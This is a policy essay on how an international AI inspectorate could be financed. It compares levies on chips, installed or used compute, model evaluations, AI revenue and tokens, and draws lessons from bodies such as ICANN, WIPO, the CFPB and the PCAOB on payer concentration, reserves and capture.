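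Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would monitor how countries regulate advanced AI. States without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have the custodians of AI hardware report the computations they run to an international agency, which could lower the permitted amount. Both plans would give an agency something it could measure and charge for, though neither includes a levy.

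Most national AI taxes are also meant to replace revenue that governments may lose if AI displaces workers, so they would have to raise far more than a regulator needs. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* repeats an argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that taxing compute now would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Their own article, Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, proposes taxing services sold to consumers differently from equipment that firms use for production. That argument is a good reason not to put a 20 per cent tax on chips, but it has little force against a charge of 0.05 per cent.

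### Six possible levy bases

A levy's income is its rate multiplied by its base. The table shows the rate needed on each of six bases to raise $200 million a year, a hypothetical budget for a medium-sized inspectorate. The base sizes are illustrative round numbers, not estimates.

| Base | Size in one year | Rate needed | Who could collect | How a payer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $400 billion | 0.05% | Chipmakers or customs offices | Buy from makers outside the agreement |
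| Installed compute | 40 million chips | $5 a chip | Governments, from a register of chips | Keep chips in a non-member state |
| Used compute | 200 billion chip-hours | 0.1 cent an hour | Cloud providers | Run a private data centre and under-report |
| Licences or evaluations | 50 models | $4 million a model | The AI body | Present a new model as an update |
| AI revenue | $200 billion | 0.1% | Tax authorities | Book the income under another product |
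| Tokens | 100,000 trillion | 0.2 cents a million | AI providers | Change how the software counts |

A large AI company could easily pay any of these rates, and they would still be low if the bases were a tenth of the size. The hard part is getting companies to report the base honestly and governments to let an international body have the money.

An international levy has one advantage over a national tax. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports the objection that taxing AI providers in one country subsidises their foreign competitors, because customers can buy the same service from abroad. If every country with a large AI industry charged the same rate, customers would gain nothing by switching. The levy would have this advantage only if the United States and China both took part.

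### Chips at sale or export

Chips are the easiest of these bases to find. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a few American companies design them. An AI body could send a handful of invoices a year, as the oil pollution funds do, and the chipmakers would pass the cost on to their customers. The body wouldn't need to know how buyers used the chips.

Export controls could also help enforce the levy. Under Belfield's scheme, a state would accept supervision to keep its access to advanced chips, and paying the levy could become another condition of that access. Companies similarly pay ICANN because they can't run a domain ending unless they do.

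A levy on sales would miss some important chips, however. Google designs its own AI chips and uses many of them in its own data centres, so those chips are never sold and have no market price. A charge on each advanced chip that leaves the factory, scaled to its processing power, would cover these as well as Nvidia's. It would also stop a chipmaker from reducing the charge by selling cheaply to a related company.

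A levy on sales also raises money only once per chip, when it is new, so income would fall sharply in a year when companies stopped building data centres, even though the existing ones still needed supervision. A body that relied on it would need a reserve like ICANN's. A levy that at first covered nearly all advanced chips might also cover much less of the market ten years later, because Chinese companies are building a separate supply. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which concentrated chipmaking makes hardware controls practical is ending.

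### Installed and used compute

A yearly charge on installed chips would give a steadier income than one on sales, but it would require a register of each chip's owner and location. Inspectors could compare the register with a data centre's electricity use, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared sites by their heat. Owners would also pay for idle chips, but few would mind paying $5 a year for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

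Charging for computation performed seems fairer, since a company that trains an enormous model would pay more than one that leaves its chips switched off. This is already possible for customers of cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft, which record how many chips each customer uses and for how long so that they can bill for it. A developer that rented 20,000 chips for 90 days would use 43.2 million chip-hours. At a tenth of a cent per chip-hour, the levy would be $43,200. The rental would cost $86.4 million if the developer paid $2 per chip-hour.

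These records don't cover companies that run their own data centres, including some of the largest AI developers, so those companies would have to report their own use. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on such self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them. Electricity meters are only a rough check because their readings don't show whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation. Software using several signals has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but in settings where nobody was trying to deceive it.

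The obvious solution is a meter inside the chip. Ansari describes three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks across the chip hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure watches everything that enters and leaves the AI chip.
- Software reads the performance counters that chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have.

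The first design would suit a levy particularly well, because a company could buy its allowance in advance, like credit on a prepaid electricity meter. It would also take up little room, since ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each come to 400 million, or half of one per cent of the transistors in an H100. But the blocks are spread across the chip and physically exposed. The enclosed processor is easier to protect, though nobody has established how much it would slow the chip down. The existing counters are the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, since engineers designed them to find faults and the chip's control software can access them.

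None of this is ready for regulators to use. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. If work began when the paper appeared in April 2026, enough chips would be in use sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034.

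A levy could use a less secure meter than an arms-control agreement needs, because nobody would break open a sealed processor to save $5. But a company or government might do so to hide a forbidden training run, and the levy's records would be evidence of that run. If the body used one meter for both purposes, payers would therefore have a much stronger reason to falsify their levy returns than avoiding the levy. It may be wiser to charge for installed chips and meter computation only for inspections.

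The Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* raises another problem with a compute tax, that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A developer that trains the same model with half the computation pays half as much tax. So far, developers have used such savings to train bigger models. Ansari reports that the computation used for the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. That trend can't continue indefinitely, but for now a compute tax is more likely to raise more than the body needs than too little, so its rate should probably fall as the base grows.

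### Licence and evaluation fees

If governments adopt the mandatory tests that the 21 countries want, an evaluation fee is the obvious way to pay for them. It would be a service fee like WIPO's. The AI body would collect it directly and could refuse to start work until the fee was paid. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release, but by agreement with developers, who have no legal duty to submit their models.

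The income would be the fee multiplied by the number of models, and it isn't clear what counts as a model. Developers release frequent updates, smaller versions and versions adapted to particular tasks. If the body charged $4 million for each new model, a company would have good reason to call its next system an update. A company might also delay a correction that made its system safer if every update incurred a fee. The body could avoid both problems by charging for the staff time and computing power each test needed, so a minor update would cost little.

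This would pay for little beyond the tests, but the body would also have to write standards, investigate accidents and look for developers that hadn't submitted their models. WIPO pays for its unprofitable work by charging applicants more than twice what an application costs to process. An AI body could do the same, but developers would object, as American patent lawyers did, and small companies and universities would find it hard to pay. The body could exempt models trained with little compute. The EU's AI Act already uses a compute threshold to place extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

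The American patent office's experience suggests that the body should charge the same fee whether a model passes or fails, and should not charge a yearly fee for each approved model.

### AI revenue and tokens

Revenue is a better base than profit, at least for now. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. If an AI body copied the profit-based ceiling on the EU's platform fee, two of the most important developers would owe nothing, and profitable companies such as Google and Microsoft would cover their share.

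The difficulty is deciding which revenue comes from AI. A chatbot subscription clearly counts. When Google shows an advertisement beside an AI-written answer, some of the income comes from AI and some from the search engine around it, and no accountant could separate them precisely. A company selling office software with a built-in assistant could decide for itself how much of the price was for the assistant. A tax authority can at least inspect the accounts, but an international body would struggle to do this without help from national authorities.

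Some politicians and business people would rather tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. Bill Gates suggested this in August 2026. Casar's bill, introduced the same month, would base its tax on both tokens and revenue. He told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that this was to stop companies from gaming the tax by changing the definition.

A tax on tokens would lack a consistent base because each developer decides how its model divides text. One model may turn a sentence into 20 tokens and another into 30, so a company could cut its tax bill by a third by using longer fragments. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* said that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble."

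Falling prices make a fixed charge per token even harder to set. The AI Daily Brief reports that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. At that rate, a million tokens that cost $10 now would cost 5 cents in a year, and a 10-cent levy on them would rise from 1 per cent of the price to twice the price. If the body cut the levy in line with prices, its income would collapse unless use grew just as fast. A percentage of revenue has neither problem, so it is hard to see what an international levy would gain from counting tokens.

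Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where a levy on revenue or tokens would not apply. A levy on chips would cover this use indirectly.

### The Secretary-General's voluntary contribution

The UN has proposed one detailed option for raising money from technology companies. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, governments asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" to help poorer countries develop AI. He set them out in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*.

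The main proposal is a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help the countries with the least AI capacity obtain a minimum of computing power, data, skills and usable models, along with a national strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no AI strategy.

Governments and charitable foundations would supply most of the money. A group of large technology platforms could also donate a small percentage of the value of "relevant technology transactions", for example 0.01 to 0.05 per cent. The report calls this "donation-based rather than taxation-based". Exchanges that trade digital assets such as cryptocurrencies could make a similar contribution, and development banks could add loans.

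The percentages are tiny, so the base has to be enormous:

| Amount raised | Transactions needed at 0.05% | Transactions needed at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 trillion | $10 trillion |
| $3 billion | $6 trillion | $30 trillion |

If the companies had four years to raise $1 billion, they would need transactions of $500 billion a year at the higher rate or $2.5 trillion at the lower. Whether this is realistic depends on which transactions count, and the report does not specify them. A few large platforms could reach these totals if everything people buy through online shops and payment apps counts, but the lower rate would raise very little if only sales of AI services do.

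The report cites Unitaid's air ticket levy as a model and puts its proceeds at more than $2.5 billion since 2006. But passengers have to pay that levy once their government adopts it, whereas a technology company could stop donating at any time. In practice the company would be making an ordinary voluntary contribution and using a formula to calculate the amount. A company that joined would also pay more than a competitor that stayed out, a disadvantage that a compulsory levy avoids.

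A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and others, including representatives of the countries receiving help, would guide the fund. Independent panels would assess its investments, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". Velasco, Adan and colleagues studied nine existing global funds in *Financing the AI Triad* (2026). They recommend that no contributor to an AI fund of this kind hold more than 20 per cent of the votes, and suggest a reserve covering twelve months of planned spending. The reserve may matter more than the voting cap, because a company with no votes can still influence a fund that can't afford to lose its donation.

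The Global Fund for AI would not test models, set safety standards or investigate companies, so donors would have less to gain by capturing it than by capturing a regulator, though a cloud company might want the fund to spend its money on cloud services. The same voluntary funding would not suit an inspectorate, because any company could stop donating after a bad inspection.

### American law and UN taxes

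The Secretary-General's mandate covered only voluntary funding. A compulsory charge would also have faced an old American objection. In a January 1996 lecture at Oxford, then Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali suggested that the UN might raise money from sources such as a small charge on air tickets. Senator Bob Dole, who was running for president, responded with a bill to stop American contributions if the UN taxed Americans or kept promoting the idea.

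Congress wrote a similar condition into the Helms-Biden agreement of 1999. Before paying the US arrears, the State Department had to certify that no UN agency had imposed a tax or fee on Americans, and that none had formally approved an effort to promote one since October 1996. The condition made exceptions for WIPO, for charges on UN staff salaries, and for fees that were "not tantamount to a tax".

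Judging by the exceptions, an evaluation fee would probably meet less resistance than a levy on every chip, because the fee resembles those WIPO charges and the levy resembles the sort of tax that Congress had in mind. The fee is more like a tax if a company can't release a model without the evaluation, but American lawmakers have accepted compulsory fees of that kind at home, including those that drug companies pay to the FDA.

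Creating the body outside the UN might avoid laws that mention only the UN and its agencies, but it would do little to reduce political opposition. Members of Trump's cabinet attacked the proposed charge on ship emissions as a tax by an unaccountable organisation, and they would presumably say the same of a charge on Nvidia. An international body also can't force a company in California to pay unless American law allows it, which would require an act of Congress or a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate.

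The United States could instead collect the charge itself and pass the money on. It already pays for oil spills from a national fund, which draws on a tax on each barrel of oil, and it never joined the international oil pollution funds. Collecting the charge nationally would be easier to reconcile with American law, but the AI body would then depend on the US government as Unitaid depends on the French government. If Congress had to approve each transfer, the levy would protect the body no better than UN dues do.

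### Washington's share of chip sales to China

The US government already takes money from the sale of AI chips. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in exchange for export licences. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, so the arrangement brought in little. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent.

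The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export-control law forbids charging for a licence application. In January 2026 the government got round these bans by imposing a 25 per cent tariff on chips bound for China when they enter the United States, through which they have to pass on their way from Taiwan. If the United States collected an international levy at export, the levy would face the same constitutional ban.

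The arrangement shows how easily a government can charge for compute at the point of sale. It needed no meters or new agency, and the rate was 500 times the 0.05 per cent in the example above. But export controls are meant to keep advanced chips from certain buyers, and the charge gives the government a financial reason to approve sales to them. If officials allow sales of $10 billion, for example, the Treasury receives $2.5 billion.

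That sum is small for a government that collects around $5 trillion a year, and the officials who decide on licences don't keep it. Trump's administration had other reasons to allow the sales. It argued that Chinese companies should depend on American technology instead of developing their own, and Nvidia lobbied hard for access to the Chinese market. The charge may have been a way to make a decision the president already favoured look like a good deal. There is no way to know whether he would have approved H200 sales without it.

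The temptation would be much stronger for an international body, because $2.5 billion would pay for the $200 million inspectorate more than twelve times over. If the body had to certify countries before they could import advanced chips, as in Belfield's plan, and drew its income from a charge on those imports, each refusal would reduce its budget. Refusing a large country might force it to dismiss staff.

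Charging the same rate on every advanced chip, wherever it is sold, would remove most of this conflict. When chips are scarce, a manufacturer that can't sell to one country sells to another, and the body receives the same amount. The American charge applies only to the sales that the controls are supposed to limit, so the government earns more from it only by allowing more of those sales.

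## Who would gain power over a levy-funded AI body, and what could limit it

A levy on compute would make an AI body depend far more on the United States than the UN does. But the individual companies that paid it would each contribute a share of the budget similar to those of the UN's largest members.

### Measuring payer concentration

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl index to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, and it works equally well for the payers who fund a body. The index is the sum of the squares of each payer's share of the body's income. It is 1 for a single payer and 0.20 for five equal payers (5 × 0.2² = 0.20). Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal payers that would produce the same index.

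The squared shares in the UN General Assembly's current scale of dues add up to an index of 0.104, about the same as if ten members paid equal shares. The United States and China account for 0.088 of that. The 175 members that each owe less than 1 per cent, as counted by the Pew Research Center (2025), together add less than 0.001, because squaring makes small shares much smaller.

The best figures on who would pay a levy on compute owners come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 25 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent. Epoch AI also estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

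Google contributes 0.0625 to the index. If the other four companies divide their 46 per cent equally, they add 0.053, which brings the total to about 0.12. A very uneven division could raise the total to 0.14, and the remaining owners could add 0.015 if none holds more than 5 per cent. The index for companies is therefore between 0.12 and 0.16, a little above the UN's.

The index is very different when compute is counted by country. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Those two shares alone put the index at 0.53, and it would reach 0.56 if a single country had all the rest.

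A levy on new chips could fall on the companies that design them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of all AI compute and Google's own designs about 20 per cent, which gives a Herfindahl concentration index of roughly 0.40. If Nvidia passed the charge on, its customers would pay it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 13, Amazon and Google for 9 each, and Oracle for 7 or 8. The index for these customers is 0.08, or up to 0.10 if smaller customers are included.

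| Payers | Herfindahl index | Equal payers with the same index |
|---|---|---|
| UN members | 0.10 | 10 |
| Nvidia's customers | 0.08–0.10 | 10–12 |
| Companies that own compute | 0.12–0.16 | 6–9 |
| Chip designers | about 0.40 | 2 or 3 |
| Countries where the compute is | 0.53–0.56 | fewer than 2 |

These are estimates based on company disclosures and analysts' guesses, and the ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the smuggled chips are equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, or about a third of China's total compute. Their owners would be unlikely to pay a levy voluntarily. The imbalance between countries will probably last, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent as much by 2028.

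### What the index leaves out

ICANN's index is about the same as the UN's. Verisign supplies an estimated 31 per cent of ICANN's income and GoDaddy 7 per cent, which together give 0.10. But the index measures how much income a payer supplies and not whether that payer can stop paying. Verisign has never cut off ICANN's money, while the United States paid nothing to the UN's regular budget in 2025.

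The index also assumes that payers act separately. If the five large American companies agreed on a common position, they would count as one payer with a 71 per cent share, and the company index would rise from about 0.12 to more than 0.50. They compete for customers, but all would want a lower levy rate, and a trade association could ask for one on their behalf.

The American government could also speak for the companies paying the levy, as it spoke for patent applicants at WIPO. Its power would depend mostly on who collected the levy. If American authorities collected it and Congress had to release the money, Washington could hold up roughly 70 per cent of the body's income, compared with 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget. If a binding law required companies to pay the body directly, Washington's threat would be much weaker, though it could still try to repeal the law.

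Under a levy on the owners of AI hardware, some of the developers the body most needed to inspect would pay almost nothing directly. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The levy would reach both developers through higher rents. It would also fall on much ordinary computing, such as the systems that choose advertisements for Meta's users. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the most advanced AI.

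Separating the firms that pay the levy from the firms the body regulates would protect it only partially. Google and Meta both own chips and develop advanced models, so they would be in both groups. Amazon and Google would also have a reason to object if the body stopped Anthropic from training a model, because they would lose rent.

### Paying for a halt

An AI body might have to order developers to stop training or releasing new models, for instance after a serious accident. If it were funded by fees on new chips or new licences, that order would reduce its budget. The American patent office also earns money when it grants a patent, but it has never had to decide whether to suspend the whole patent system.

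Suppose an inspectorate with an annual budget of $200 million orders a 12-month halt to large training runs, and companies respond by buying half as many chips. For simplicity, assume the market is otherwise steady and chips last five years, so each year's purchases normally replace a fifth of the stock.

Under a levy on sales, income falls by half. The body is $100 million short and needs a reserve equal to six months' spending.

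Under a yearly levy on installed chips, the loss builds up slowly. At the end of the halt there are 10 per cent fewer chips than there would have been, and over the year the average gap is 5 per cent. The body loses $10 million, or about 18 days' spending. But each chip that nobody bought would have paid the levy for five years, so the loss continues after the halt ends:

| Loss of income | Levy on sales | Levy on installed chips |
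|---|---|---|
| Year of the halt | $100 million | $10 million |
| Each of the next four years | 0 | $20 million |
| Sixth year | 0 | $10 million |
| Total | $100 million | $100 million |

Both levies raise the same total because each chip brings in the same amount over its life, but the installed levy gives the body more time. The body needs a reserve of only $10 million if it can reset its rate every year, but the full $100 million if the rate is fixed for six years. A good compromise is to copy the oil pollution funds and divide each year's budget by the number of registered chips, so that nobody has to negotiate a new rate after a halt.

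For now, growth in chip sales reduces the shortfall that a drop in purchases would cause. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the levy charged a constant amount per unit of computing power, it would still raise $250 million in a year when purchases were half the level expected from this growth, more than the year before. The body would still face a shortfall if it had already lowered its rate in expectation of growth.

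Licence fees would leave the largest gap, because a body funded entirely by fees for new models would lose the whole $200 million if it halted them all. A halt would also cost money to enforce, since inspectors would have to check that data centres weren't training models in secret. If that raised spending by a quarter, each reserve would need another $50 million, bringing the totals to $150 million for a levy on sales, $60 million for a levy on installed chips with a yearly reset, and $250 million for licence fees. A reserve of 16 months' spending, which is ICANN's target, would be about $267 million, enough to cover any of the three.

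A reserve that size would let the director order a halt without laying anyone off. It would help less with an indefinite halt, because companies could see from the published accounts how long the money would last.

### A rate fixed by formula

A funding formula spares an agency from negotiating its income every year, but whoever wrote the formula can usually rewrite it. This happened in 2025 to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans.

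When Congress created the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it wanted to stop the financial industry from using the yearly budget to cut the bureau's funding. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, therefore pays the bureau what the bureau's director says it needs, up to a ceiling that Congress set at 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The banks that the bureau supervises pay it no fees.

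In May 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to two, rejecting payday lenders' argument that the constitution required Congress to control the bureau's money more closely. But in July 2025 Congress cut the ceiling from 12 per cent to 6.5, which lowered the most the bureau could draw that year from about $823 million to $446 million. Senate Republicans had first proposed a ceiling of zero. They dropped that proposal after the Senate's adviser on procedure found that it didn't belong in a budget bill, which they could pass with a simple majority.

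The bureau's own leadership was a bigger problem. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who was also President Trump's budget chief, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money. In April he tried to dismiss nearly 90% of the staff, and a judge blocked the dismissals the next day. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could pay the bureau only out of profits, when the Federal Reserve had been losing money for about three years. A federal judge rejected that argument on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million.

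An AI body with a funding formula in its treaty would be safer than the CFPB in one way, because no single legislature could change the treaty. But member states choose the directors of international bodies, so they could still appoint one who didn't want the money. The treaty could at least make the payments automatic, so that the director wouldn't have to request them.

### Collection by someone other than the body

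If someone other than the inspecting body bills companies for the levy, inspectors can't offer a company a lower bill, and a company can't offer to pay early in return for a favour. Cloud companies are the obvious collectors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers by recording large customers' computing use, checking who those customers are, and in some cases refusing to serve developers that break the rules. Airlines already do similar work when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding, as do banks when they check customers to prevent money laundering.

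The same billing records would support a levy, though Heim and colleagues don't propose one. The weakness is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also develop AI models, so they would be collecting money from their competitors.

An independent collector avoids that conflict. American telephone companies pay a share of their revenue from interstate and international calls into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet service, including in rural areas and schools. The federal communications regulator sets the rate, and a separate non-profit company sends the bills. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement six to three in June 2025.

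The levy is still collected reliably, but its base has shrunk as customers have moved to services it doesn't cover, and the rate rose from about 6 per cent in 2000 to more than 36 per cent in 2025. The base of an AI levy could shrink in the same way if "AI revenue" were defined narrowly, even if the collector were honest.

### Charging someone other than the regulated firm

Before 2002, American auditors paid for their own oversight, including a small body called the Public Oversight Board. In 2000 the board planned special reviews of whether the largest firms were independent of their clients, but the profession's trade association refused to pay for them. The following year the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts.

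Congress replaced the old system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines auditors. Listed companies supply most of its money, in proportion to their market value, and stockbrokers pay a smaller share. Auditors pay only minor registration and annual fees, but they help enforce the companies' payments because they normally may not approve the accounts of a company that is behind on its fee.

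The new system ended the threat that had stopped the reviews in 2000, because auditors no longer have significant money to withhold. But it didn't stop them from seeking influence in other ways. From 2015, KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for using the stolen information to alter past audit work and for other misconduct.

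The recent pressure on the PCAOB has come from the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's procedural adviser ruled that this provision could not stay in the budget bill, the same bill that cut the CFPB's funding ceiling. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chair in July 2025 and appointed a mostly new board in January 2026.

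The new board has been scaling back the PCAOB. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a rule that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has since approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, about an eighth less than the $399.7 million of 2025 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The cut was not caused by inflation, a growing workload or any payer's refusal to pay.

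Auditors could also lose from the SEC's plan to ease some of the audit rules that followed Enron. Accounting firms are fighting to keep more than $400 million in fees that the plan puts at risk, according to Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. Listed companies, which pay both the auditors and the PCAOB, would save that money. Nothing suggests that paying the PCAOB fee gave these companies influence over the plan, but a body that charges third parties should expect them to have their own interests.

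For AI, the closest equivalent would be a levy on chips or data centres that paid for inspections of developers. A cloud company could refuse to rent chips to a customer that owed money, much as an auditor can withhold approval. This separation between cloud company and developer would work best for OpenAI and Anthropic, and hardly at all for Google, which is both.

### A ceiling tied to cost

A compute levy could easily raise too much money. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that installed capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that growth continues, a fixed charge per unit of computing power that raised $200 million this year would raise $660 million next year and about $2.2 billion the year after. No inspectorate could spend that much money well, and governments would soon find other uses for it.

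One way to limit a levy is to tie it to a budget that legislators approve, as the United States did for pipeline safety. A 1986 law charged pipeline companies fees, based on measures such as pipeline length, to pay for the government's safety programme. It capped the total at 105 per cent of what Congress had approved for the programme. One company sued, arguing that Congress had given an official its power to tax. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in 1989, partly because the law set clear limits on the fees.

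Unlike the ceiling on the EU's platform fee, this kind of ceiling doesn't exempt companies that make a loss. But the dispute then shifts from the levy's rate to the budget. A government that can't get the levy repealed can vote for a smaller inspectorate, which automatically lowers the levy.

### Mixed income

Two sources of income protect an agency only if either one alone can pay for its essential work. The FDA relies on both company fees and taxes. From December 2018 to January 2019, a political dispute left much of the US government without a budget for 35 days. The FDA used fees it had already collected to keep reviewing medicines, but it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee. It also suspended most routine inspections of American food factories, because taxes paid for those and the law didn't let it use the drug companies' money.

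The medicines side therefore held steady while the food side didn't. An AI body would face the same problem if it paid for investigations with member states' dues and for tests with developers' fees. Whenever a large member stopped paying, the investigations would stop while the tests continued. The rules should let the body spend levy income on both.

### No payer vote on the budget

Payers without votes can't openly block a budget, but they may still hope that money will get them a hearing. In 2001 Enron considered giving $500,000 over five years to the foundation behind the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body in London that writes accounting rules used worldwide. An email from Enron's auditor, which US senators released the next year, showed that an Enron executive wanted to know whether a donation would bring access to the people making the rules. Paul Volcker, whose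 advisory group had argued for keeping the UN dependent on governments, chaired the foundation's trustees. Enron never made the donation.

The separation held, but Enron went bankrupt before testing it much. Compulsory payments give a company less leverage, because it can't offer money it already owes as a gift. Private negotiations between the payers and the body, like those between drug companies and the FDA, can undo this benefit.

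An AI body would also have to decide whether to give the payers' home governments a vote. The United States would probably insist on one, and refusing would be hard to justify because the country would also be a member. A rule that last year's budget continues if members can't agree on a new one, like the rule in WIPO's patent treaty, would limit what any government could gain by blocking the budget.

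### The case for letting payers object

All these safeguards make it harder to cut off an agency's funding, and some people object to them for that reason. Firms that pay for an agency have good reason to notice waste. Patent applicants helped to expose that WIPO didn't know how much it cost to process an application, which member states had accepted for years. The PCAOB's chair earned more than $670,000 a year until the SEC cut the pay for the post by about half for 2026. Listed companies supplied most of that money but had no vote on the salary.

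AI developers would also know things that the body didn't, such as whether a test measured anything useful, or whether a six-month wait came from careful work or a shortage of competent staff. Limits on the body's own power matter too. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in the CFPB case, thought its funding let a powerful agency escape the control over spending that the constitution gives to Congress. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) favours a large role for compute in regulation, but lists the centralisation of power among the risks of this approach. It recommends leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls periodically. An international body that could halt AI development and collect its own money would be a clear example of such centralisation.

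Still, companies can object to a levy they can't withhold, as Meta and TikTok did with the EU's platform fee. An AI body could publish the cost of each test, pay outside auditors and let companies appeal to an independent panel. These measures would give companies less power than a threat to withhold payment, and some complaints that deserved attention would have no effect, as happened with the objections to ICANN's removal of the .org price cap.

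Governments would have to provide the rest of the oversight, and WIPO's experience suggests that they lose interest when they pay almost nothing. That alone may justify keeping some dues. If dues covered a quarter of a $200 million budget and were divided according to the UN's scale of assessments, the United States would owe $11 million a year. Withholding it would cost the body 5.5 per cent of its income, which a modest reserve could cover. It is less clear whether $11 million would be enough to make the US government examine the body's accounts.
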